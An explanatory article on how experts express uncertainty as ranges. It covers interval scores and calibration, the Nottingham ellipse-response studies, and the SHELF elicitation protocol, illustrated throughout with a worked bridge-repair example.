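# Expert uncertainty as ranges: interval responses compared with SHELF and multi-step probability elicitation

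## What is a range estimate, and how can it be judged?

A range estimate is a judgement about an unknown quantity, given as a lower and an upper bound. People make such estimates casually ("four to five hours" for a drive) and formally in expert elicitation, which uses a planned set of questions to get a person's judgement into numbers. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, describe elicitation as a tool for critical decisions that have to be made even though data are missing or uninformative, such as how to respond to an invasive species or a new virus.

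Suppose a city has to close a bridge for repair and asks an engineer how many weeks the work will take. She answers 40. This is a point estimate, a single best value, and it doesn't show how far off she might be. An engineer who has repaired a dozen identical bridges and one who is guessing at the state of the foundations could both answer 40, but the city would be wise to hire a temporary ferry on different terms in each case. It is also unclear whether 40 is the most likely duration, the average of the durations she can imagine, or the duration that the repair is as likely to exceed as not. These values differ when a job could finish a year late but not a year early.

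Now suppose she gives 30, 40 and 54 weeks as her lower, middle and upper values. The city cannot interpret the outer two numbers until she adds her stated confidence, the probability she gives that the true value lies inside the range. Suppose it is 50%, with a 25% chance that the repair takes less than 30 weeks and a 25% chance that it takes more than 54. Her three numbers are then quantiles, which are values with a stated probability that the truth lies below them. Her 25% quantile (the lower quartile) is 30, her 50% quantile (the median) is 40, and her 75% quantile (the upper quartile) is 54. Statisticians write the range as [30, 54] and call it a central 50% range, because the true value is as likely to fall below it as above it.

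The engineer's three quantiles are points on a probability distribution, which spreads a total probability of 100% over all possible durations. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) treats such a distribution as the end product of elicitation. The engineer puts 25% below 30 weeks, 25% between 30 and 40, 25% between 40 and 54, and 25% above 54. Her quantiles don't show whether the top 25% lies mostly under 60 weeks or extends past 100.

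The city could instead ask ten engineers for one number each and treat the spread of their answers as the uncertainty. Hanea and colleagues mention this option but recommend asking each expert for a distribution, which is more demanding but captures much more. For example, if none of the ten engineers has inspected the bridge's foundations, they may all say 40 out of habit, and the spread will be tiny even though they know very little.

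Bayesian statisticians use a bet to explain what a 50% probability means for a repair that will happen only once and so has no repetitions to count. The engineer names a price at which she must be willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the repair takes between 30 and 54 weeks. If she names 50 cents, her probability is 50%. Couso and Dubois (2014), in *Statistical reasoning with set-valued information*, call this reading clever but debatable, partly because experiments show that people with incomplete knowledge do not choose as if they held one exact probability.

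### Ranges that express ignorance and ranges that are the answer

"1 to 6" is a complete and certain answer if somebody asks which numbers are on a standard die, but if they ask what the next roll will be, it means that one of these numbers will come up and the speaker does not know which.

Couso and Dubois call the first kind of set conjunctive and the second kind disjunctive. All members of a conjunctive set are part of the answer. Their examples include the stretch of time an activity takes up and the languages a person speaks. A disjunctive set contains mutually exclusive candidates, only one of which is right, as when someone who only roughly knows a president's birth date gives an interval of years. The interval describes the person's knowledge and is likely to change as the person learns more, unlike the set of faces on a die.

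The bridge repair includes both kinds. "The bridge will be closed from week 10 to week 50" describes a conjunctive set, because the closure covers all of those weeks. "The repair will take 30 to 54 weeks" describes a disjunctive set, which the engineer may narrow to 38 to 46 after divers inspect the piers. "Repairs like this take 30 to 54 weeks" is ambiguous. It may describe how much past jobs differed, or it may be a loose way of stating her doubt about this job. If an elicitor leaves the wording open, one engineer may report the spread over old bridges and another may report doubt about the new one, and the elicitor will have no way to tell the two kinds of answer apart.

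The distinction also affects what an analyst can calculate. From lists of the languages people speak, an analyst can calculate exactly what share of them speak English. If heights are known only as ranges, the analyst can calculate only a lower and an upper limit for the share of people above a given height. People whose whole range lies above that height count towards both limits, and people whose range straddles it count only towards the upper one.

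Hit rates, calibration and the scores below apply only to disjunctive ranges, because they compare a range with one true value. In Couso and Dubois's strict sense, every value outside a disjunctive set is impossible. The engineer's [30, 54] is a weaker claim, because she gives a 50% probability that the true value lies outside it.

### Hit rate, calibration and width

If the repair takes 45 weeks, the engineer's range contained the truth. One hit is weak evidence of skill, since a 50% range should miss half the time, so judging her takes many ranges. The hit rate is the share of an expert's ranges that contain the true value, and calibration is the agreement between the hit rate and the stated confidence. Over twenty separate jobs, a calibrated engineer who gives 50% ranges should catch about ten true values, but by chance alone her count will fall between 6 and 14 in about 96% of such sets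 of twenty. A short record can therefore reveal little beyond large calibration errors.

Overprecision means giving ranges too narrow for the stated confidence. Many papers call it overconfidence, but that word also covers two other faults. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates the three, defining overestimation as thinking one's own performance better than it was and overplacement as wrongly thinking oneself better than other people. A person can have one fault without the others. For example, an engineer who is sure her repair will take 70 to 72 weeks, and who then finishes in 50, has been overprecise but has underestimated her own performance. Moore and Healy found overprecision the most persistent of the three, with 90% ranges containing the truth less than half the time.

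Hit rate is not a sufficient test of an expert's ranges, because she can always raise it by widening them. A forum post written with Matthew Mandelkern gives the example of putting the population of the United Kingdom between 1 million and 1 billion. That range is certain to contain the right answer, but it is uninformative. Narrower ranges are more informative because they rule out more.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that a weather forecast based on the historical record, such as Seattle's past maximum temperatures on 4 July, is calibrated by construction but often not sharp (that is, not narrow). Similarly, if the middle half of all past bridge repairs took between 12 and 150 weeks, the city's engineer could quote [12, 150] for every bridge and be right about half the time, but the city would learn nothing about this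 bridge in particular. Gneiting and Raftery say a forecaster should aim to be as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated.

People who receive estimates also care about width, sometimes more than about whether the range contains the true value. In Yaniv and Foster's *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), participants ranked estimates by preference, and the rankings fitted a model in which accuracy and informativeness trade off. In one of these studies, also described in Yaniv and Foster's *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), participants compared two estimates of the number of United Nations member countries in 1987, 140 to 150 and 50 to 300, knowing that the true number was 159. Ninety per cent preferred 140 to 150, although only the wider range contained the true number. The 1997 paper adds that a listener can appreciate a narrow range at once, while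 the penalty for a miss comes only when the truth is known, perhaps much later. An engineer who wants to please the city council on the day therefore has a reason to give a narrow range such as 38 to 42.

The 1997 paper measures accuracy relative to claimed precision by dividing the distance between the truth and the expert's best estimate (or the midpoint of the range) by the width of the range. If the truth is 159, the estimate 120 to 140 gets a ratio of about 1.5 and the estimate 130 to 132 a ratio of about 14, although the two miss by almost the same distance. The ratio always falls as a range widens around the same midpoint, so it needs a penalty for width, which Yaniv and Foster's model adds as a separate term. The interval score combines accuracy and width in one number.

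### The interval score

Gneiting and Raftery trace this score back to work by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972. They write it with a minus sign, so that higher is better. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, leave the minus sign out, so that lower is better, and that version is the easier one to work with. For a central range [l, u] with stated confidence 1 − α,

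score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the truth falls outside the range).

The interval score is the width of the range plus a penalty if the truth falls outside it. For an estimate in weeks, the penalty is 2/α points for each week by which the range misses, where α is the probability the expert assigned to values outside the range. A 50% range has an α of 0.5, so each week adds 4 points. A 90% range has an α of 0.1, so each week adds 20, because the expert claimed to be more certain that the range contained the truth.

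The engineer's 50% range for the repair is [30, 54] weeks, and a more cautious colleague's is [26, 62]. If the repair takes 60 weeks, the engineer scores 24 for width plus 4 × 6 for the miss, a total of 48, and the colleague scores 36 for width alone. If it takes 45 weeks, both ranges contain the truth, so the engineer scores 24 and the colleague scores 36.

| Actual duration (weeks) | Score of [30, 54] | Score of [26, 62] |
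|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64 | 60 |
| 45 | 24 | 36 |
| 57 | 36 | 36 |
| 60 | 48 | 36 |
| 80 | 128 | 108 |

The narrow range does better if the repair takes between 27 and 57 weeks, even if that misses the range by up to three weeks. Otherwise the wide range does better. It would take many repairs to show which engineer scores lower on average.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can expect no better score than the one she gets by reporting her true belief. The interval score is proper. To see why, suppose the engineer is choosing her upper bound and believes that the repair has a 32% chance of running past 50 weeks, 25% past 54 and 18% past 60. Moving the bound up by one week adds 1 point of width but saves 4 points if the repair runs past the new bound. At 50 weeks the expected saving is about 4 × 0.32 = 1.28 points, more than the 1 point added, so she should go higher. At 60 it is about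 4 × 0.18 = 0.72 points, so she should go lower. The best bound is 54, where she believes the chance of an overrun is 25% and the expected saving equals the 1 point added. The same reasoning puts the lower bound at 30. At any other confidence level, the penalty is 2/α points per week, so the best bounds leave a probability of α/2 beyond each. If the score is what she cares about, she gains nothing on average by narrowing her range to look expert or widening it to be safe.

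*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) uses an equivalent rule to train forecasters. The rule multiplies the width by α/2 and counts the distance of a miss once. For the engineer's 60-week case, this gives 6 + 6 = 12, a quarter of 48. Rescaling every score by the same factor does not change anyone's best answer.

A simulation by Gneiting and Raftery shows that the interval score can be used to detect poor ranges when hit rate and average width cannot. They generated a series of numbers whose uncertainty changed from step to step and compared three methods of setting 95% ranges over 100,000 forecasts. The first method followed the true uncertainty at each step. The second gave the same range every time. The third kept the average width as small as possible for a 95% hit rate by shrinking its range to a single point when the uncertainty was greatest. All three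 had hit rates within a tenth of a percentage point of 95%. The third method had the smallest average width, at 3.79, compared with 4.00 for the first and 5.45 for the second. The first method had the best interval score (lower is better), at 9.55, compared with 10.64 for the third and 16.09 for the second.

The interval score is in the units of the question, so an average over weeks of repair and millions in cost would depend on the choice of units, and two experts' averages are directly comparable only if they answered the same questions. The score also ignores the engineer's middle value: her range of [30, 54] scores 24 points whether the truth is 31 or 40. Bracher and colleagues, who scored forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths, use a weighted interval score that takes the median into account. With one range and a median, it adds half the distance between the median and the truth to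 α/2 times the interval score, and divides the sum by 1.5. For the engineer, with her median of 40, a 60-week repair gives (10 + 12)/1.5, or about 14.7, and a 45-week repair gives (2.5 + 6)/1.5, or about 5.7.

### Three families of method

All of these calculations require a stated confidence, which some ways of asking don't produce. A one-step interval response is a single range that the expert types or draws on a scale, usually with no probability attached. Multi-step interval methods ask for the bounds, the best estimate and the confidence in separate questions. Structured protocols add rules about who takes part and how analysts combine the answers. The best known are the Classical Model, the IDEA protocol and the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF). In SHELF, a group of experts ends with one full probability distribution.

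## What does a single drawn or typed range record?

The quickest way to get a range is to ask for it in one step. The engineer can type 30 and 54 into two boxes, set the two handles of a slider, or draw the range. Researchers at the University of Nottingham developed a drawn version, the ellipse response, for ordinary questionnaires. The respondent sees a line labelled at each end and circles the part that contains her answer. Software finds the left and right edges of the ellipse and stores them as the lower and upper bounds.

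Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell (2020), in *Capturing Richer Information*, tested the format on respondents who had read a short page of instructions. Under those instructions, a wider ellipse means more uncertainty, range or vagueness. Someone who doesn't know the answer should circle the whole line, and someone certain of an exact answer should draw a single vertical stroke. If the right answer is itself a range, the ellipse should cover every correct value. The same mark therefore serves for both conjunctive and disjunctive ranges, and Ellerby and colleagues did not design the format to distinguish them.

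Suppose the city gives the engineer a line from 0 to 100 weeks and she circles 30 to 54. The file then records only those two numbers, from which an analyst can calculate a midpoint of 42 and a width of 24. It doesn't record her middle value, 40, or the 50% probability she attached to the range. Ellerby and colleagues use the midpoint to describe where on the line an answer lies, but they warn that it may not be the respondent's best estimate. Here it is two weeks too high, because she sees more room for the repair to run late than to finish early. If the line had ended at 52 weeks, the software would also have cut her range off there. Typing the two numbers records the same information without this cutoff.

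DECSYS (Discrete and Ellipse-based response Capture SYStem) is the open-source program that collects the ellipses. It runs on a local network or online and can mix conventional and interval questions in one survey. Ellerby, McCulloch and colleagues (2019) present it as a way to reduce the labour of collecting and processing ranges on paper, which they think had discouraged researchers from using ranges.

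### Neutral and "don't know"

Most questionnaires let respondents give only a single point. On a Likert-type scale they pick one of several ordered options, often five, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and on a visual analogue scale they mark one point on a continuous line. In 1982 the political scientist John Aldrich and colleagues let survey respondents choose several points on an opinion scale, and concluded that the usual single point forces "a false precision of response". The table shows how three people might answer the same question in each format.

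| Respondent's view | Five-point scale | Visual analogue scale (0–100) | Ellipse (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly neutral | 3 | 50 | 48 to 52 |
| No idea | 3 | 50 | 0 to 100 |
| Agrees, unsure how strongly | 4 | 75 | 55 to 95 |

The neutral person and the ignorant one give identical answers on both point scales but draw very different ellipses. Survey designers often add a "don't know" box to separate the two, but Ellerby and colleagues object that uncertainty comes in degrees. Someone who knows a little must either guess and hide her doubt, or tick the box and discard what she knows. A follow-up question about confidence would record the degree of uncertainty, but it doubles the number of questions, and her confidence may have changed by the time she answers it.

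Replacing the five boxes with a continuous line does little on its own. *Slider versus Likert scales* compares two groups who reported their mood in daily life, one using a Likert scale and the other a slider. The correlation between pleasant mood and stress was −.49 for the Likert group and −.48 for the slider group, and neither this nor two similar measures differed significantly between the formats. If the ellipse captures more than a point scale, the gain has to come from the second bound.

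### The Nottingham validation study

Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell tested whether people use the width of the ellipse systematically or draw it more or less at random. They recruited 40 people aged 18 to 50, averaging about 26 and mostly from the University of Nottingham. Each answered 63 questions on a touchscreen with a stylus, which took 30 to 40 minutes.

The first part tested whether people could use the format at all. Respondents looked at a chart of pet lifespans, such as 15 to 20 years for a cat and 8 to 12 for a large dog, and copied the ranges for eight animals onto the line. People can evidently transcribe a range they have in front of them. The mean correlation between the printed and drawn ranges was .97 for midpoints and .89 for widths. Ellerby and colleagues also calculated the squared errors, because a correlation would not reveal someone who drew every range at half its proper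 width. These correspond to a typical error of about 7 points on a 100-point line for midpoints and 6 for widths.

In the second part, respondents had to work out the range themselves. They saw six sets of 35 marbles, each marble blue or yellow, arranged in five rows of seven. For each set, they drew one ellipse on a line from 0 to 7 to show how many blue marbles were in each row. They did this first with one marble per row visible, then with four, then with all seven, for a total of 18 questions.

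A respondent may draw a wide ellipse in this task for two reasons. If three marbles in each row are hidden, she cannot know the count, and her range is disjunctive. If she can see every marble and the rows have between two and five blue ones, "2 to 5" is the complete answer, and her range is conjunctive.

Ellerby and colleagues' benchmark was the range from the smallest to the largest number of blue marbles that any row could contain, given what was visible. The midpoints of the responses followed the benchmark closely (mean correlation .90), and the widths followed it less closely (.75). The typical width error was about 31 points out of 100, or just over two marbles, which is five times the error in the copying task.

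### Hidden marbles and visible differences

A regression model in the journal version, *Capturing richer information*, separates the two reasons for width. If we leave out the terms for the share of blue marbles, none of which had a statistically significant effect, the model is

width = 0.004 + 0.78 × H + 0.99 × D − 0.89 × H × D.

Width is measured as a fraction of the whole line. H is the fraction of marbles that are hidden, and D is the largest difference between rows in the number of visible blue marbles, divided by seven.

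When all the marbles are visible and the rows differ by three blue ones, the model predicts a range 3.0 marbles wide, which matches the actual spread. When the visible rows are identical but three marbles in each are hidden, the count could still vary by three, but the model predicts a range only 2.4 marbles wide. With six hidden in each row, it predicts 4.7 where six are possible. The hidden-marble coefficient is significantly below 1 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.95). Ellerby and colleagues conclude that respondents understated their ignorance but not the spread they could see, and they connect this shortfall with the usual finding of overprecision.

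The difference between the two coefficients is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the visible-difference coefficient runs from 0.75 to 1.24 and overlaps the interval for the hidden-marble coefficient, and Ellerby and colleagues did not test the two against each other. The figure of 0.99 also applies only to sets in which no visible marble is blue, because the full model has a further term that lowers the coefficient as the share of blue marbles rises. When half the marbles are blue, the estimate is about 0.83, close to the 0.78 for hidden marbles. The extra term is also very uncertain, and 40 people are too few to establish whether the coefficients differ.

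It is also debatable whether 0.78 shows overprecision. The benchmark counts every possible value, however unlikely, but the instructions asked for an estimate with a width that showed "your degree of uncertainty". The midpoints rose by about half a marble for each hidden one, as if respondents gave each hidden marble an even chance of being blue. If the chance was in fact even, then with six marbles hidden, a range of 4.7 in the middle of the possible values leaves out only the two extremes (all six blue, or none) and contains the true count for a given row about 97% of the time. With three hidden, a range of 2.4 contains it 75% of the time. Nobody asked respondents what probability they meant their ranges to cover. Both hit rates are too high if they meant 50%, and the second is too low if they meant 90%.

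The model's last term is negative and applies when both reasons for width are present. If three marbles per row are hidden and the visible parts of the rows already differ by three, the final counts could span six, but the model predicts a range of about four. Ellerby and colleagues offer two explanations, and the data fit both. People may find it hard to add the two kinds of width, or they may reason that the hidden marbles could even out the visible differences, which would be sensible. In two of the six sets, the average ellipse grew as more marbles came into view, because the new marbles revealed larger differences between rows than people had expected.

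Ellerby and colleagues suggest that asking for a conjunctive range might help reduce overprecision, but they did not test this. For the bridge, an elicitor could first ask the engineer how long comparable repairs have taken, which she may report accurately, and then ask about this one. She would still have to decide how similar this repair is to the others.

### Vague questions and invented words

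Most questions in the third part had no known right answer. Ellerby and colleagues varied the clarity of the wording or the picture, and in most cases respondents drew wider ellipses when the question was less clear. They gave wider ranges for the temperature in England than for the temperature in July or December, and wider ranges when a question joined two topics ("I like reading books and watching television") than when it asked about one. They also gave wider ranges for the number of cars in a picture, where it was debatable whether some vehicles counted as cars, than for the number of vehicles.

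One comparison used three rows of eight marbles. The average range for the number of blue marbles was 1.9 points wide on a 100-point line when every marble had one solid colour, and 10.3 when the colours shaded from blue into green. It was 20.6 when several marbles were patterned in blue and yellow, which made it unclear whether a partly blue marble counted.

Respondents also rated how well common words ("talkative"), rare words ("garrulous") and invented words ("brendacious") described them. Nobody circled the whole line for a common word, but about half of the answers to rare words and most of the answers to invented ones covered the whole line. Questionnaire designers could use this test to find words that their readers don't understand. However, some respondents marked only the centre point for an invented word, as they might have on a five-point scale. An analyst would read that mark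 as a confident neutral answer, so the ellipse separates "neutral" from "don't know" only when respondents remember to use it that way.

The format did worse with a question that asked what a recycling rate of 10% would become if it increased by 50%. The answer is 15% if the increase is relative and 60% if it means 50 percentage points. Someone who noticed the ambiguity could have circled everything from 15 to 60, but only a minority did. The rest answered for one reading, apparently without noticing the other. The average range was three times as wide as for an unambiguous question about doubling the rate, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .16). The ambiguity showed up mainly as disagreement between respondents. A range records the doubts a person is aware of, so an engineer who takes "repair" to exclude repainting will not widen her range even if the city includes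 it.

The study has other limits. Its respondents were mostly young and mostly from one university, and none of the questions called for professional expertise. Everyone answered the questions in the same order, so practice could have affected the later answers. The marble task always ran from six hidden marbles to none, so respondents became more familiar with a set as they got more information about it. Each person took the survey only once, so the study could not test whether the same person would draw the same range again. Ellerby and colleagues found that respondents liked the format, but nobody tried another format for comparison.

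### Is a wide range a sign of doubt or a habit?

Some of the 40 respondents drew wide ellipses throughout, and others drew narrow ones. The regression model estimates how far each person's answers sat above or below the average. This spread between people was about 0.02 of the line for midpoints and about 0.17, or 1.2 marbles, for widths. All the respondents saw the same marbles, so much of the spread in widths probably reflects different ideas of how wide an ellipse should be.

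The same pattern appears in a marketing study with DECSYS. In *Insights from interval-valued ratings of consumer products*, Ellerby, Miles and colleagues had 40 people look at and taste eight snacks, rate each on six attributes and say how likely they were to buy it. The order of questions was random within each stage. The ranges showed that many people were very unsure how ethical the products were, which a retailer or regulator might want to know. But the width of people's attribute ratings did not help predict how likely they were to buy, and the width of their buying answers depended far more on the person than on the snack. On a scale where the overall spread of widths is 1, the spread was 0.85 between people and 0.08 between snacks. Some people may have been less sure of what they would buy, so this is weaker evidence of habit than the marble results.

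*Measuring the variability of personality traits with interval responses* (Kloft, Snijder and Heck, 2024) included the repeat test that the Nottingham study lacked, and used a slider with two handles instead of an ellipse. Its 224 participants, again mostly young, rated how well adjectives described them over the past year, and did so again six to eight weeks later. They rated half of the adjectives on the two-handled slider and half on an ordinary one. The width of the range was meant to show how much a person's behaviour varied between situations, so this was a conjunctive use. Widths from the two occasions correlated at .81 for extraversion words and .73 for conscientiousness words. The location of the ranges agreed closely with ratings on the ordinary slider, with correlations of .88 or higher, so adding a second handle did not impair the measurement of the trait.

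The widths, however, failed another check. Widths for two different traits should be only loosely related, since a person's sociability might vary a good deal between situations while her tidiness hardly varies at all. They correlated at .94 or more. Kloft and colleagues had listed possible causes before they saw the data. People may differ in how variable they are in general, or they may have a stable preference for wide or narrow ranges. The study does not show which explanation is right, but Kloft and colleagues conclude that the slider may not suit the measurement of variability in personality.

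A person's preference for wide or narrow ranges does not seem to carry over from one kind of task to another. *Discriminant validity of interval response formats* (Kloft and Heck, 2024) examined what widths measure in tasks including personality ratings, forecasts of votes, estimates from pictures, estimates of health risks, and judgements of what words such as "likely" mean in numbers. According to the summary in *The Interval Consensus Model* (Kloft, Siepe and Heck, 2025), widths on the two personality scales were again correlated, while widths on each of the other tasks formed a roughly separate cluster. A person who gave wide ranges for votes, for example, did not necessarily give wide ones for health risks. Kloft, Siepe and Heck take this as a sign that ranges suit questions about a probability or frequency that could in principle be measured.

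Together, these studies give more support for comparing one person's ranges across questions than for comparing different people's ranges on the same question. If the engineer circles a 24-week range for the bridge and a 6-week range for a culvert, she is very likely less sure about the bridge. If her colleague circles a 10-week range for the same bridge, he may know more than she does, or he may just tend to draw smaller ellipses.

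The ends of the line complicate comparisons even between one person's ranges. A range centred on week 90 of a 100-week line cannot be more than 20 weeks wide, while one centred on week 50 can cover the whole line. Kloft, Siepe and Heck adjust for this in their model, whose main purpose is to combine many people's ranges. The model treats a range from 80 to 90 as wider than one from 40 to 50 because the first has less room to spread, although subtracting the lower bound from the upper gives 10 weeks for both.

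### Ranges from professionals

In *Interval Agreement Weighted Average*, Zhao, Wagner and colleagues list trials of interval questions outside psychology laboratories, in cyber-security, consumer research, healthcare and environmental management. The environmental work includes a 2016 study of human values in conservation planning and a 2022 study in which experts assessed key definitions in environmental planning. Ranges suit questions about definitions because a definition can fit a case more or less well, but no later event will show whether an expert's range was right.

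Cyber-security is closer to the engineer's problem. Kloft, Siepe and Heck describe how an organisation can ask experts for the risk of an attack on each part of its computer systems, as a range from the best case to the worst. But if an expert puts the risk for one component at 20% to 40% and an attack follows, nobody can tell from that attack whether the risk was 20%, 40% or 80%. Checking the range would require a long record of similar components.

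How long a bridge repair takes is easier to check, because the bridge reopens on a known date. None of the studies described here asked professionals to draw or type ranges for quantities like that and then compared the ranges with the outcomes.

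## How does SHELF turn judgement into a probability distribution?

A session using the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) produces a probability distribution over possible repair times and a written record of how a group of experts reached it. An ellipse drawn from 30 to 54 weeks gives the city only a range, without probabilities. Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, statisticians at the University of Sheffield, developed SHELF as a package of documents, templates and software, and O'Hagan describes a whole session in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*. A facilitator who knows about elicitation rather than bridges runs the session, and a recorder takes notes and may also operate the software.

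### Before anyone gives a number

The group first has to agree on what it is estimating. "How long will the bridge repair take?" could be counted from the day the bridge closed or the day the contractor arrived, and may or may not include repainting. The facilitator might propose "the number of weeks from the day the bridge closes to the day all lanes reopen", and every expert has to accept the wording before the session continues.

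O'Hagan recommends four to eight experts, since more people usually lengthen the discussion without adding knowledge. He would not invite anyone who defers to another participant, such as an engineer's own assistant, and he suggests that a senior expert with immovable opinions send them in writing. Oakley, Ren and colleagues (2025) wrote *Technical Support Document 26* for the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which evaluates medicines for the British health service. They advise recruiting people for their knowledge of the subject, not their skill with probability, because the training covers probability.

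The organisers then put the evidence into a dossier, which for the bridge would hold the records of earlier repairs, the divers' inspection report and the contractor's timetable. The experts read a draft and send in anything that is missing. People give extra weight to evidence that comes easily to mind, which is often recent or their own. The dossier keeps the rest in view, so an engineer who spent last winter on a repair that went badly wrong will also see the records of uneventful ones.

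Next the experts practise on quantities unrelated to the job. Hicks, Colson and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation of Prior Information for Use in Acceptance Sampling*, mention medal counts at future sporting events and the share of uninsured drivers in American states. O'Hagan has also made an online course, because when the European Food Safety Authority made an early attempt to elicit distributions by email, the answers showed that the experts had either not read or not understood the instructions. Hicks and colleagues want the group to practise together just before the real questions, even if its members have taken the course.

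The recorder writes up each stage on a template. One template lists the people present and their conflicts of interest. Another, completed for each quantity, holds the definition, the judgements and the reasons without names, so the city can later read the experts' arguments but not see who made them.

### Why the limits come before the median

Each expert first writes down privately a lower and an upper plausible limit, chosen so that she would be very surprised if the true value lay outside them. The engineer writes 15 and 110 weeks. The facilitator then asks her to imagine hearing that the repair took 112 weeks. If she would assume somebody had made a mistake, her upper limit can stand. If she can think of a way it might have happened, she should raise the limit. The facilitator also announces the lowest and highest limits in the group, and the experts reconsider their own.

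O'Hagan gives two reasons for asking about the limits first. People who start from a best estimate tend not to move far enough from it, so their ranges are too narrow, and thinking about the extremes first should counter that. He also expects the upper and lower limits to influence the expert's median in opposite directions, so that their effects roughly cancel. He did not measure this, and the effects may not cancel. For example, limits of 15 and 110 have a midpoint of about 62, so their effects need not balance at a median of 40.

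O'Hagan deliberately does not define the plausible limits as the ends of a 95% range. In one of his training courses, participants imagined driving a customer to Heathrow Airport and gave an upper bound for the journey time. Some gave a time they were 95% confident of beating, and others a time they were "almost sure" of beating. The first bounds averaged about 90 minutes in both groups. This single small sample suggests that people interpret "95%" as "very likely" and would give much the same number for 99%. SHELF therefore leaves the outer limits vague and takes its probabilities from the middle of the distribution, where the questions are easier to answer.

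### Quartiles by bisection

The engineer now divides her range into equally likely parts, a procedure called bisection or the quartile method:

1. She names a duration that the repair is as likely to exceed as not. She says 40 weeks, which is her median.
2. She takes the durations below 40 and names a value that splits them into two equally likely parts. She says 30, her lower quartile.
3. She does the same for the durations above 40 and says 54, her upper quartile.

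The engineer hasn't had to state any percentages. *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), a guide from Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, offers a bet as an aid. Would she be equally happy to stake £10 on "under 30 weeks" and on "30 to 40 weeks"? If she prefers the second bet, her lower quartile is too low, and she should raise it until she has no preference. At the end she checks that all four parts seem equally likely to her.

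Hicks and colleagues describe a different order, in which the expert gives the quartiles before the median. That order doesn't work with bisection, because the lower quartile splits the range below the median, so the expert needs to know the median first.

The wording of the first question matters more. Dstl suggests asking for the most likely value, to avoid confusing the expert with the word "median". The two values differ for a repair time because its distribution is lopsided. On the curve the facilitator fits to the engineer's answers below, the most likely duration is about 33 weeks and the median is 40. If she answered Dstl's question accurately, the facilitator would build the distribution from a median about seven weeks too low.

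### Tertiles, probabilities and roulette

The quartile method is one of four that SHELF facilitators use. The table shows how the engineer might express the same belief in each.

| Method | The facilitator fixes | The engineer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Quartile | 25%, 50% and 75% | 30, 40 and 54 weeks |
| Tertile | one third, one half and two thirds | 33, 40 and 48 weeks |
| Probability | 28, 44 and 56 weeks | 20% below 28, 60% below 44, 20% above 56 |
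| Roulette | ten bins of 10 weeks, from 10 to 110 | 1, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 counters |

In the tertile method, the expert gives her median as before, then two values that divide the range into three equally likely parts. The quartile and tertile methods are variable interval methods, because the probabilities are the same for everyone and the expert chooses the values. In fixed interval methods, such as the probability and roulette methods, the values are set first and the expert gives probabilities for them. Oakley and colleagues know of no conclusive evidence that either approach is better in general, but they recommend variable intervals because the answers can always be used to fit a curve.

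In the probability method, the facilitator names values and asks the expert for probabilities, but the expert may treat those values as hints. O'Hagan tested this on about 180 people over ten courses. He asked for the probability that England and Wales had more than 8 million Muslims at the 2011 census, and the probability that they had more than 2 million. The half who got the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both questions. This happened in every course, with one exception for one of the questions. SHELF facilitators therefore avoid this method in the private round and use it in the group stage, when so many numbers have already come up that three more should do little harm.

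In the roulette method, the facilitator divides the plausible range into about ten bins, and the expert stacks counters in them. With 20 counters, each represents a 5% probability, and the engineer places 25% below 30 weeks and 50% below 40, matching her quartiles. Experts find the method easy, and they see the shape of their distribution as they build it. O'Hagan suspects that some build a nice shape instead of thinking about probabilities.

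The choice of bins also affects the answer, because people tend to spread probability evenly over the categories they see. O'Hagan asked course participants how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. One group saw a single bottom category, "less than 60", and gave it 7.7% on average. Another group saw that category split in two and gave the two parts a total of 10.4%. The sample was small, and O'Hagan says the result supports this tendency but doesn't prove it.

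Bins that are too wide cause a different problem. Suppose the facilitator had offered the engineer only two bins, "0 to 50 weeks" and "50 to 100 weeks", and she had put 70% in the first. The fitting software normally needs at least one cumulative probability between 0 and 40% and another between 60% and 100%, and her answer supplies only the second. According to SHELF's change log, the software can still fit an exponential curve when an expert uses only two adjacent bins. For the bridge, that curve would be highest at zero weeks, which no engineer believes.

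### Fitting a curve to three numbers

Three quartiles leave open how the probability spreads within each quarter, so the facilitator fits a smooth curve. The usual rule is least squares. For a family of curves with adjustable parameters θ, the software looks for the θ that minimises

R(θ) = Σ (pᵢ − F(xᵢ; θ))²,

where xᵢ is one of the expert's values, pᵢ is the probability she put below it, and F(xᵢ; θ) is the probability the curve puts below it. For the engineer, the sum has three terms, for 25% at 30 weeks, 50% at 40 and 75% at 54.

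A lognormal curve is a natural candidate for a duration because it starts at zero and has a long upper tail. If a duration is lognormal, its logarithm follows a normal curve, whose quartiles lie 0.674 standard deviations either side of the median. The engineer's lower quartile gives a standard deviation of ln(40/30)/0.674 = 0.43 on the log scale, and her upper quartile gives ln(54/40)/0.674 = 0.45. The two nearly agree, so a lognormal curve suits her answers, and 0.436 is a good compromise. The exact least-squares fit also moves the median from 40 to 40.1 weeks, a negligible change. The fitted curve puts 25.2% of the probability below 30 weeks, 49.7% below 40 and 75.2% below 54.

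The 5th and 95th percentiles of a normal curve lie 1.645 standard deviations from the median, so for the engineer they are

40 × e^(−1.645 × 0.436) ≈ 20 weeks and 40 × e^(1.645 × 0.436) ≈ 82 weeks.

She never mentioned either number. They follow from her quartiles and from the choice of a lognormal, and a different curve would have given different ones:

| Curve fitted to 30, 40 and 54 | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
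|---|---|---|
| Lognormal starting at 0 weeks | 20 | 82 |
| Lognormal starting at 15 weeks | 23 | 94 |
| Normal | 12 | 71 |
| Each quarter spread evenly between 15 and 110 weeks | 18 | 99 |

All four curves match her quartiles to within three percentage points, yet their 95th percentiles differ by as much as 28 weeks. The normal curve also implies a probability of about 1% that the repair time is negative. A fitted curve is weak evidence of an expert's view of the extremes until she has reviewed them.

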